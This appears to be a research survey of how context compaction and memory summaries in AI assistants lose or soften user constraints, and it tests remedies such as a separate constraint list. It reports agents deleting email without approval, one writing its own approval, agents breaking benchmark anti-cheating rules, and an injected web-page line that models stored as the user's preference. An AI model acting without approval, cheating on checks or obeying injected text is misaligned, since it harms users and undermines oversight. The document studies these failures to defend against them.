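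Repeating the instruction didn't fully fix the problem, perhaps because some summaries had also changed the task. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional email and spam. Even with the instruction repeated, one agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and acted on it. Another asked for confirmation and deleted email in the same turn.

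The test is small. The 100 sessions share 20 histories, and finding no deletions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. No comparison group continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the 30 sessions might have gone wrong anyway. Still, the difference between 37% and 8% suggests that losing the instruction mattered.

### How often constraints survive

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 constraints of five types in a larger set of experiments called ConPact (COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper).

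| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant may do | Draft emails, but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Don't write my phone number in any file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

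The researchers inserted each constraint into the first user message of 150 long histories: 50 ordinary chats, 50 records of agents using tools and 50 of agents doing research. Each constraint began with "For the rest of this session". A compressor then summarized the history, and a judge model checked whether the summary still contained the constraint. The model's verdicts matched a human's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

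The table shows how often the constraint survived. The GPT-5.4-mini results come from fewer but longer histories, with 220,000 tokens each compared with about 100,000 for the others.

| Compressor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
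| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The compressors kept 17% of the constraints on average, but GPT-5.4-mini kept half and the others averaged 6%. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which probably explains why the prompt did so well with GPT-5.4-mini on research. The same section didn't help in chats.

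The chat histories are also the least realistic. Each joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics end to end, and even a careful human might doubt that a rule from the first conversation still applied in the last. However, the open models also did badly on the 100,000-token research histories, which did not need to be joined this way.

Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes, such as an instruction to ignore certain error messages. No compressor kept more than 28.6% of them, which suggests that the losses don't come only from inserting artificial rules into unrelated text. But a study of real coding sessions, described in the next section, found that 81% of constraints survived. Wang and colleagues tested only one commercial model, a small one, and considered longer tests on flagship models too expensive.

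### From the summary to the action

To measure compliance, the researchers asked a model to choose between two responses, one of which broke the constraint. For example, the user might ask the assistant to email Sarah, and the model could either show a draft or send the message. A model will sometimes choose the right response without knowing the constraint, so the researchers also calculated *effective retention*:

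(c_summary − c_none) / (c_end − c_none).

Here c_summary is the compliance rate when the model has the summary, c_none is the rate with a full history that never contained the constraint, and c_end is the rate when the constraint directly follows the summary. With gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt and the tool-use histories, these rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore 28%, lower than the share of summaries that kept the constraint (36%).

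Compression only partly explains low effective retention. With the full history, which included the constraint, the model complied only 65.1% of the time, which would give a score of 36% on the same formula. Compaction reduced compliance by just over four percentage points in this case, so most of the shortfall existed before compaction. Two smaller models complied more often with a summary than with the full history, even though fewer than one in five summaries kept the constraint.

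Very low effective retention scores mean little, because shortening the history can change a model's answers for other reasons. LLMLingua-2 kept none of the constraints and still scored up to 7.8%.

Compaction did much more harm when the model could write its own response or call a tool instead of choosing from two options. On six constraints that suited this test, compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, hardly better than the 27.8% without any constraint. When the constraint was placed after the summary, compliance was 99.7%. Writing responses and calling tools is closer to how people use assistants, which suggests that the multiple-choice results understate the harm.

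### Why the compressor drops them

One likely reason is the prompt's instruction to include whatever will help continue the task. A model can keep deleting spam without a record that it needs permission, so the rule can seem unimportant by that standard. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to include every lasting constraint, retention in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. Most constraints still disappeared, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

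Compressors also do better with constraints that are close to the compaction prompt, which comes after the history. The results for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool-use histories show this pattern clearly when arranged by distance. The distances are approximate because the researchers chose positions by counting user messages.

| Distance from the end of the history | Kept, 100,000-token history | Kept, 50,000-token history |
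|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 36% | – |
| 50,000 tokens | 57% | 59% |
| 25,000 tokens | – | 70% |
| Near the end | 80% | 81% |

Doubling the length of the history made almost no difference when the distance stayed the same. The start of a long session is therefore the worst place for a user to state a rule.

Summaries also hardly grow with the history. In Wang and colleagues' tests, histories ten times as long produced summaries 0.84 to 1.28 times as long, usually 350 to 850 tokens. Cim and colleagues found a similar pattern and suggest that models learned a typical length from the summaries in their training data, many of which are about 500 tokens long.

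A short rule would still fit in the summary, but the summary's nearly constant length makes the compressor more selective, and it keeps what seems relevant to the task. This would explain why retention reached about 90% for short histories of 10,000 tokens in the tool-use setting. But the comparison at equal distances suggests that, for long histories, the compressor's difficulty picking up distant instructions matters more than the lack of space.

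When Cim and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b for a very detailed summary of 96,000 tokens of history instead of a concise one, its summaries grew from about 800 tokens to 4,100. This contradicts their conclusion that models largely ignore requests for more detail. They got still longer summaries by dividing the history into blocks and summarizing each one separately, with the earlier text available for context. These summaries kept more of the facts needed to answer questions. The method might also help preserve constraints, since each block comes at the end of its own prompt, but Cim and colleagues tested only factual questions.

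Chance also affects what a summary leaves out. When Cim and colleagues summarized the same 96,000 tokens ten times, the standard deviation of the summary's length was between 43% and 172% of the average, depending on the model. The contents varied too, so a compressor may keep the approval rule in one run and drop it in another.

Users can make a rule a little more likely to survive summarization by how they phrase it. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 24% of plainly worded constraints in tool-use histories. Starting the constraint with "This is an important constraint" raised this to 38%, and "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%. Using both gave 37%, no better than one alone. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, but few people would repeat a rule that many times.

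Type made a smaller difference. Compressors tended to keep preferences best and process rules worst, but even the best average for any type was only 36%, with gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt.

### Keeping constraints outside the summary

Wang and colleagues record constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summary to keep them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each new user message for an instruction meant to last. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to the list, which the software attaches to the end of every summary. This avoids both likely causes of loss, because the small model does only this task and processes each message as it arrives.

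The list contained the inserted constraint in 94% of tool-use histories, 95% of research histories and 90% of chats. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The same model complied only 65% of the time when given the full, uncompressed tool-use history, so the list also works as a reminder. Reading all the user messages in a history of 100,000 tokens took at most 13 seconds.

The extractor did worst on action constraints, which include approval rules, catching 88% of them overall and 83% in chats. An assistant that misses about one in eight of these constraints still needs another safeguard against sending or deleting email without approval.

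The extractor might also have missed Yue's instruction. It is prompted to record only rules that would clearly still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to ignore instructions about the current task. "Don't action until I tell you to" could easily count as an instruction about the current task. In the inbox test, the researchers repeated the instruction themselves instead of using the extractor.

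The extractor can also make the opposite mistake and turn a one-off request into a permanent rule. The retention test doesn't penalize this because it checks only whether the inserted constraint is on the list. Another problem is that the method as described only adds to the list, so a rule stays there after the user withdraws it. A later section covers a different approach, which is to train the compressor itself to keep what matters.

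For a few dangerous actions, a designer can avoid depending on the model's memory. The deletion tool in the inbox test deleted emails as soon as the agent called it. If the software had first asked the user to confirm, a summary that left out the approval rule could have led to an unwanted question, but not to an email being deleted without approval.

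## What repeated summarizing does to instructions

An assistant that works for weeks in one session compacts its history many times. Each time after the first, the compressor works from the last summary and whatever has happened since, so it reads each of the user's original messages only once. If the first summary leaves out "Do nothing until I approve", no later summary can include the rule unless the user repeats it or the assistant comes across it elsewhere, such as in a file.

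A chain of summaries is more likely to lose a rule than a single summary of the full history, because once one summary omits the rule, later ones can't recover it. Suppose a compressor keeps the rule 90% of the time. Any summary written from the full history has a 90% chance of containing it. If each summary is instead written from the previous one, the tenth contains the rule only if all ten steps kept it, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In the error recursion for approximate information states, an early omission like this can lower the reward at every later turn.

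Colaco and Lahjouji tested repeated summarizing with a small model that read a document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts. When the model repeatedly replaced its memory with a summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts. When it kept the pieces and looked up the relevant one for each question, it recalled about 95%. They had predicted that doubling the number of summaries would more than double the errors. Recall was lowest with the most summaries, but it was already poor with few, so the result doesn't establish that prediction.

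In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested how well instructions survive repeated summarizing. They placed 20 unusual project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries where three is normal, in an 88-turn conversation. Of these decisions, 91% remained after one round of summarizing, 62% after two and 46% after three. But the text also shrank each time, to a ninth, a seventeenth and then a thirty-first of its original length, so repetition may not account for the whole decline.

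### Scores that hold while rules disappear

The largest test with strong models is by Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on three benchmarks of long tasks. In PaperBench, an agent replicates a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from the documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model. The researchers compared five ways of compacting the history:

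- The agent's own model writes a summary, which is the usual method.
- The software also clears the output of old tool calls.
- The software also saves the full history to a file that the agent can open later.
- The software deletes the model's earlier reasoning before the model writes the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

They also varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest setting and only two at the highest, yet its scores hardly changed. Neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6, the other model with a million-token window that compacted often enough to judge. Gemini rarely reached the threshold. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward.

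None of the alternatives scored higher than the usual method. Having the smaller model write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's score. Saving the full history to a file didn't raise scores either.

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appear once, in the first message. The compaction prompt asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", yet many summaries left the rules out:

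| Model | Rules missing from the average summary, of 3 | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

A model judged which rules each summary still contained. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand, and in most disagreements the model had counted a rule as present when the researcher had not, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

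Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's ability to reread the program it is writing from disk after every compaction. The rules exist only in the conversation, and an agent can pass the benchmark's tests without them.

### Whether each round loses the same share

Across the three models that compacted often, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, so 69% survived. The simplest model of repeated summarizing assumes that 69% of the remaining rules survive every further round, independently of what happened before. It fails badly:

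| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Share surviving | Share predicted by constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 2% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | less than 0.01% |

Between the first and tenth compactions, the average loss was only about 7% of the remaining rules per round. One likely reason is that some rules are more fragile than others, whether because of their wording, because they seem irrelevant to the work, or because the model is bad at keeping rules. The fragile ones disappear early, leaving the ones that tend to survive. Suppose half the rules have a 97% chance of surviving each round and the other half 41%. Then 69% survive the first round and 37% survive all ten, which is close to what happened. The first compaction may also be harder than later ones, because the compressor has to find the rule in a long history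 instead of copying it from a summary.

That two-group example predicts 32% survival at the fifteenth round and 20% at the thirtieth, which is too high. The changing mix of models contributes to the overestimate. With the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 28 compactions per run and Claude Opus 4.6 only five, so the late summaries come mostly from the model that drops the most rules. The 2.65 rules missing at the thirtieth compaction are close to that model's overall average of 2.73. Few runs got that far, and the end of the curve reflects GPT-5.3-Codex more than repeated summarizing in general.

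The mix of models can't explain the whole rise, though. If each model always dropped its average number of rules, Claude Opus 4.6 would need to have written at least two-thirds of the first summaries to bring their average down to 0.92. That is unlikely, since all three models worked on the same tasks. The mix also can't make the constant-loss model fit, because it makes late survival look worse than it would be for a fixed set of models.

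Multiplying the loss from one compaction by the number of rounds therefore doesn't predict the total loss. In these runs the first summary did more damage than any later one, so it is the one most worth checking.

### Why 81% and 17% can both be right

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with an agent through at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated and that still applied. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge model.

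Summaries dropped some types of constraint far more often than others. They lost only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. An approval rule for email is a process instruction.

ConPact, the test of inserted side constraints, found an average survival of only 17%. Both figures describe a single compaction, so repetition doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because over a third of the constraints counted in the real sessions were feature requirements, and ConPact had nothing like them. But even process instructions survived 64% of the time in the real sessions, so there must be other causes.

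The choice of model is probably the largest reason for the gap between the two studies. Most of ConPact's compressors were small models with public weights, while the real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On ProgramBench, where every model had the same rules and prompt, the average summary contained 83% of the rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% with GPT-5.3-Codex. That difference is larger than the gap between the two studies.

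ConPact's constraints came at the very start of long histories that were often unrelated to them, whereas real users state constraints throughout a session, about their current work. The extraction step left out any constraints that belonged to finished tasks. The judge also accepted constraints that the summary clearly implied but did not state.

The email user's approval rule governs how the assistant works, and the user gave it once, at the beginning. Instructions with these features did worst in both studies, so 81% is too high an estimate for this rule, even with a strong model.

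### Whether a missing rule changes what the agent does

A dropped rule does no harm if it never becomes relevant or if the agent would have followed it anyway. In ProgramBench runs with no cheating before the first compaction, agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that came up again and 26 of the 137 kept ones. Agents broke dropped rules at a higher rate in both comparisons, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

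Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule in 12 runs. In ten of them, it did so before any summary existed, so compaction did not cause that cheating.

Changing only the compactor gives a cleaner test. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) does this with a coding session in which the agent had found a way to do the task exactly as the user had asked. It freezes the session and runs it forward many times, with different compactors or with none. Compaction dropped the agent's decision, which changed the agent's behaviour. This shows that the loss can matter, though one session can't show how often.

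### Rules that remain but stop binding

A summary can also mention a rule without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using three agents in sequence. The first reviews a request and correctly identifies something that forbids it for now, the second writes a handoff note, and the third acts on the note without seeing the full policy. In their main example, nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document to a vendor. The note describes the approval as a formality to complete later. The third agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the document.

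They call a rule deactivated when the note no longer makes the action conditional on resolving the problem. The rates depended on how the note was written:

| Handoff note | Rule deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| States the rule directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed, with fixed fields for the rule | 28% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval for someone else to sort out | 77% | 61% |
| Compressed over several steps | 97% | 32% |

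The 97% figure is weak evidence about repeated summarizing because a model simulated all the steps within one response, and the instructions could also change how the note framed the rule. Deactivation also includes omission. Of the notes compressed over several steps, 74% no longer recorded the missing approval at all, so most are not cases of softening alone.

Sun and colleagues added single items back to matched notes that had led to forbidden actions 81% of the time. Stating only that approval was missing reduced the rate to 73%, while adding a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. A summary for the email user should therefore say both that the user hasn't approved the reply and that the assistant must not send it. In a related test, telling the last agent to check for authorization cut forbidden actions from 85% to under 2%, but it didn't fix the notes for anyone else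 who relied on them.

Under a tight word limit, models drop restrictions on the use of information far more often than they weaken them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, had models pass on information that came with restrictions such as "for the scheduler only". When the note could have at most 25 words, three models dropped 25% to 39% of the restrictions and weakened only 1% to 7%, but kept all the facts needed for the task. They dropped these restrictions even though the original texts averaged just 29 words.

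Softening is less frequent there, but it can do nearly as much harm as omission. The same researchers gave agents private information with warnings of different strengths and counted how often it leaked:

| Warning | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 79% | 73% |
| "Use discretion" | 73% | 50% | 38% |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 13% | 10% | 4% |

A compressor that changes a privacy rule from a ban to "use discretion" removes much of the protection, but a check that tests only for a mention of privacy would still count the rule as retained.

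Wang, Goyal and colleagues also passed notes through three real handoffs. When each agent received the whole previous note, the limits weakened only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance. When each agent recalled only part of the note, the limits' survival score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek. Leaks did not rise steadily, because later notes sometimes lost the private fact along with the limit on its use.

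The two studies' results probably differ because a word limit pushes the writer to cut the rule, while a deadline or an existing plan pushes the writer to keep it in a form that lets the work continue.

### Drift toward a typical user

*Iterated learning*, a theory from research on language evolution, suggests how instructions could change when they are repeatedly rewritten. It describes a chain in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (2019) describes simulations in which each generation learns a language from a limited set of examples produced by the generation before. This limit, called the transmission bottleneck, changes the language at every step. A length limit could have the same effect on instructions in a chain of summaries.

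In 2007 Griffiths and Kalish analyzed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data d from the previous learner, forms a belief about the possible hypotheses, picks one at random according to that belief, and produces data for the next learner. The probability of moving from hypothesis h to hypothesis h′ is

T(h′ | h) = Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d | h).

This step leaves the distribution of hypotheses unchanged if it already matches the learners' prior, meaning what they would believe without any data. Under fairly general conditions, a chain that starts anywhere else converges to the prior, so the original evidence eventually has no influence. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies this result by running such chains to identify a language model's default assumptions.

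An assistant's prior about a new user is roughly what a typical user wants. Suppose one user in ten wants to approve every email, and each note correctly conveys whether the user does 90% of the time. If the original user does want to approve every email, the chance that the assistant still believes this is 45% after one handoff, 24% after two and 15% after three. It eventually settles at 10%, the same as for a user the assistant knows nothing about.

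If each reader picked the more likely answer and the notes were right 85% of the time, the rule would be lost in a single handoff. A note in favor of approval would raise the probability that approval is required from 10% to only 39%, so the reader would still conclude that the user doesn't need to approve anything.

Real assistants differ from this model in two ways that slow or stop the drift. A compressor can copy a written rule word for word, which makes the note almost free of noise. Each summary also draws on new messages from the user, whereas the chain in the theorem receives no new evidence. But a user has little reason to repeat an approval rule that is working.

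None of these experiments shows such drift in users' preferences. Zahn and Chana come closest, since their model went back to ordinary defaults once it had lost a decision. But they chose only decisions that differed from the default, so a model that lost a decision and then guessed sensibly would look as if it had drifted. A proper test would also include common preferences, and check whether summaries replace rare preferences with common ones or omit them.

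In one documented case, a user's preference was lost through simple truncation. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), a model rewrote its summary of a user after every session. The user's favorite skincare brand moved from 40% of the way through the summary at session 8 to 93% at session 30. The summary then outgrew its word limit, the software cut off the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. At session 50, the only line about skincare concerned the user's niece.

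Repeated rewriting can also work well. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a user whose assistant kept rewriting a summary of what she liked. The summary retained lasting preferences, such as a minimum restaurant rating of 4.3, through tasks where they didn't matter. On her 20 tasks, the assistant did better than one that searched stored records, mostly because the search missed preferences that were in the records.

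### Rewriting each summary from the record

One remedy is to write each summary from the original history instead of from the previous summary. Liu (2026) tested this in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Players fail without the rules but nearly always succeed when given a 300-character statement of them. Scores range from 0 to 5, and each sequence has eight games in the same world.

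Liu compared four arrangements, averaging the scores over the last four games. The table gives the results for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where it lost the most by passing on notes:

| What the player has | Score |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note, written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, with a new agent for each game | 4.29 |
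| The full record, with the same agent throughout | 4.24 |

Passing on notes loses 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 points in total. Writing each note from the full record recovers 1.82 of those points, or 70%. The 300-character limit on notes accounts for most of the remaining loss, and changing the agent accounts for none of it. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% of its loss, but the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also worse at summarizing a full record, recovered only 40%. These figures come from each model's worst worlds. Over all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 61% of a much smaller loss.

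Asking the writer to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference to the score. Allowing the note to be 1,500 characters long raised the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

The record helps because GPT-6.1 Sol's notes rarely added facts that earlier notes had missed. The model copied facts fairly well, and 89% of correct facts in one note were still correct in the next. But only 14% of missing facts appeared in the next note. Some rules become clear only after several games, and by then the earlier notes have discarded the observations that would have revealed them.

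Many of a user's wishes are like this. If the email user deletes an exclamation mark from one draft, the edit means little, and a summary can reasonably omit it. The same edit in three drafts over three weeks shows a preference, but an assistant working from successive summaries may never see the three edits together. Losing the approval rule is a different failure, because the user stated that rule outright and the assistant only had to copy it.

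Rewriting the summary from the full record requires more reading. With a compaction after every 100,000 tokens, the compressor reads about 800,000 tokens over eight rounds if it works from the last summary and the new text, and 3.6 million if it rereads everything. The record will eventually outgrow the context window, and the compressor will then have to search it or read it in parts.

Liu's games also have no user and no instructions to obey, so it is unknown how much the method would help with an approval rule. Rereading the history gives the compressor another chance to include the rule, but compressors are worst at keeping instructions from the start of a long history. The rule could be missing from one summary, return in the next and then disappear again. A separate list of constraints, like the one ConPact tested, would avoid this.

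## Keeping up when users change their minds

A separate list of constraints protects a rule from careless summarizing, but the user may later change the rule. Suppose the email user, who began with "Do nothing until I approve", makes three more remarks over the following months:

- March: "You can send routine replies without asking."
- April: "Go back to checking with me before you send anything."
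- May: "Priya's emails are fine, you can answer those yourself."

*Supersession* occurs when a later statement replaces an earlier one. After the May remark, the assistant should ask before sending anything except a reply to Priya. All four remarks concern whether it may send an email, so a search of the history could return any of them. If the search returns only the March remark, the assistant will send emails without approval, based on a sentence the user did write. The assistant needs the current *state*, meaning the rules now in force and whom they cover.

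### What the assistant has to track

Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, study how later decisions replace earlier ones in logs of computer permissions. Offices of different ranks grant, withdraw and reconfirm a service's permission to write to a database or other resource. A decision stands until an office of equal or higher rank changes it or, for some grants, until it expires. A model that has these rules must determine whether a given service may currently write to a given resource.

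The histories come in pairs that differ only in one detail or in the order of the events that decide the answer. In one history, an office grants a permission, withdraws it and then reconfirms it, so the answer is yes. In the other, the reconfirmation comes before the withdrawal, so the answer is no. A method that records which events occurred but not their order will get one of the two wrong. Guo and Guo average the accuracy on yes and no cases, so guessing scores 50%.

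An information state that is updated with each event is enough to answer every such question. For each permission, it holds the last decision that took effect, the rank of the office that made it and any expiry date. It also records groups of services and the times when a resource accepts changes. Its size depends on the number of permissions and hardly at all on the length of the log. In the benchmark, 281 bits are always enough, while a log of 256 events takes about 7,000 tokens.

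The state has to include ranks even though nobody asks about them. For the direct permissions of 24 pairs of services and resources, ignoring expiry dates, recording the current answers takes 24 bits, but a memory that also allows later events to be processed correctly needs 62. Without the rank of the current decision, the assistant can't determine whether the next event should change anything. Dan and Ben posed the same problem, since the assistant should treat them alike now but differently later.

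### What ignoring order costs

Many memory systems score stored sentences for relevance and pass on the best ones. Guo and Guo prove a limit for any memory that selects lines without regard to their order. Suppose it keeps b lines, and m events of equal rank concern the permission in question, alternating between yes and no. Even a perfect reader then has an average error, over the two histories in a pair, of at least

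1/2 − b/(m − 1).

With b = 3 and m = 21, this is 0.5 − 3/20 = 0.35. An example shows where the number comes from. A user grants a permission, then withdraws and restores it ten times, making 21 remarks. The twin history has the last two remarks swapped, so it ends with a withdrawal.

A selector that ignores order can't distinguish the ten withdrawals, so it can't favor the one whose position differs between the two histories. It can do no better than keep three withdrawals at random, which gives it a 30% chance of including that one. If it does, the reader can identify the real history from that withdrawal's date. Otherwise the reader has to guess and is wrong half the time, so the error rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This assumes the reader knows when all 21 remarks were made, but not which were withdrawals. A memory that keeps only the latest remark makes no errors.

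The bound covers keyword search, search by similarity of meaning, and importance ratings that a model gives to each sentence separately, provided the scores ignore dates. Sorting the selected sentences by date afterwards doesn't help, because the one that matters may not have been selected. The bound doesn't cover summaries written by a model that reads the history in order.

Few users change their minds 20 times, and with three remarks the bound is zero even if the memory keeps only one. But real search can do much worse than the bound. Keyword search led to the wrong answer half the time in a test with five events and two lines kept, where the bound is also zero.

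Favoring recent lines fixes this problem but creates another. If a high-ranking office makes a decision and lower-ranking ones then issue four orders that don't take effect, a memory of the last four lines contains nothing useful, and the error is again 50%. A memory therefore has to keep the last event that *took effect*, which requires applying the rules about rank as events arrive.

### Long logs and explicit state

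Given the full log, open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored 72% to 86% after 8 or 16 events, and 48% to 55% after 256. They had particular trouble with restored permissions. At 64 events, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 11 of the 19 services whose permission an office had withdrawn and then restored. An email assistant with this fault would keep asking about Priya's emails after the user had told it to stop asking, which is annoying but safer than acting on a permission the user has withdrawn.

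Stronger models handle longer logs, but the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b still scored lower with the log than with an explicit state, by four points at 256 events, seven at 512 and about ten at 1,024. On a second set of logs, about export shipments, it scored 98% at 256 events and 72% at 1,024, compared with 100% at 1,024 when given the state. A log of 1,024 permission events is only about 23,000 tokens long, so these failures occur well within a modern context window.

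Guo and Guo compared several kinds of memory at 256 events:

| What the model reads | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 64% | 73% | 68% |
| Lines found by keyword search | 59% | 66% | 68% |
| Ledger that the model keeps itself | 50% | 60% | – |
| State that the model updates from parsed events | 59% | 58% | – |
| State that a fixed rule updates from parsed events | 80% | 84% | 89% |
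| True state | 83% | 86% | 91% |

To keep the ledger, the model rewrote a list of current permissions after every 16 events, without knowing which permission it would be asked about. Only eight of Qwen2.5-14B's 80 final ledgers mentioned that permission, and space was not the problem, since the model used an average of 171 of its 256 tokens. It removed entries it considered inactive and never restored them. An approval rule that the user has suspended for a month could disappear in the same way.

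The same model, shown one line at a time, turned 35,743 of 35,744 lines into correct records of who had decided what. When a fixed program applied these records to the state, models reading the result scored 80% to 89%, but scores fell to 58% and 59% when a model applied the records itself. Most of the remaining errors with the fixed program came from models misreading a correct state.

Parsing the log into a state costs more at first because the model has to be given its instructions again for every line. Using the state becomes cheaper than rereading a 256-event log after about 19 questions without caching, or about two with it. An assistant that checks its rules before every email would soon reach either number of questions.

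Compression itself doesn't explain the advantage. Guo and Guo also tried keeping the whole log and, once the question arrived, picking out every line the permission depended on. The two models in the main comparison scored 78% and 89% this way, about the same as with the parsed state. But this required knowing what the permission depended on. For a reply to Priya, that means finding the general approval rule as well as the remarks that name her.

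### Which mistakes wear off

A model that parses users' remarks will misread some of them, and how long the effect lasts depends on the kind of mistake. If all remarks have equal rank, misreading the April remark matters only until the assistant correctly reads a later one on the same subject. If the assistant has a 10% chance of missing each remark entirely, a misreading has a 10% chance of persisting after one later remark and a 1% chance of persisting after two. In a simulation that also reversed the meaning of 5% of events, the final error was about 14% whether there had been three events or 33.

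Mistakes about rank can last much longer. For example, the top office may make a decision, and lower offices may then issue orders that shouldn't change it. If the parser gets the rank wrong 6% of the time and there are three ranks, each later order has a 3% chance of being mistaken for a top-level decision and overriding the real one. The simulated error rose from 24% with two such orders to 37% with eight and 70% with 32. An order mistakenly given top rank also blocks later corrections from any office below the top.

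An assistant may store a passing remark as a firm rule. Suppose a user in a hurry writes "just send it, stop asking", and the assistant records "User does not want to approve emails". Weeks later the user says, "I'd have liked to see that one." An assistant that gives firm rules priority will take this as a comment on one email and keep the rule. If it had stored the first remark as applying to a single email, it would have had no rule to overturn.

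*Remembered as Brief* (2026) includes an extreme case. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro summarized a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants. Both then saved "prefers very short answers and does not want warnings" as the user's own preference, every time. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's to everyday questions about matters such as health and money left out something critical, almost always without telling the user. The models were wrong to give text from a web page the same authority as the user's own words.

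Some designs try to keep passing remarks out of lasting memory. The voice assistant in *Jarvis* (2026) saves "I usually spend forty dollars" as a fact about the user but treats "only sixty tonight" as a condition on the current task. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) proposes rules under which a one-off choice can never count as a lasting preference. In *Jarvis*, only an explicit correction can replace a saved record. This protects the user's real rules from stray remarks, but a stray remark that does get saved is hard to remove, and the assistant misses changes the user never states.

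### Permissions are not preferences

The permission logs come with written rules for which events replace earlier ones, but even those rules can be unclear. Guo and Guo gave the policy and the format of the parsed events to a coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to write the update program. The program's answers differed from the benchmark's in 257 of 2,000 histories, all because the format didn't specify whether reconfirming a withdrawn permission restores it. After they settled this, the program matched the benchmark on every history.

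Nobody has written such a policy for a user's remarks. "Priya's emails are fine" might cover only routine replies, or everything, including contracts. A later remark can also add an exception, such as the long reply to a bereaved friend, without replacing the earlier one. *CUPID* (2025) is a benchmark of users whose preferences depend on the person, place or tool involved.

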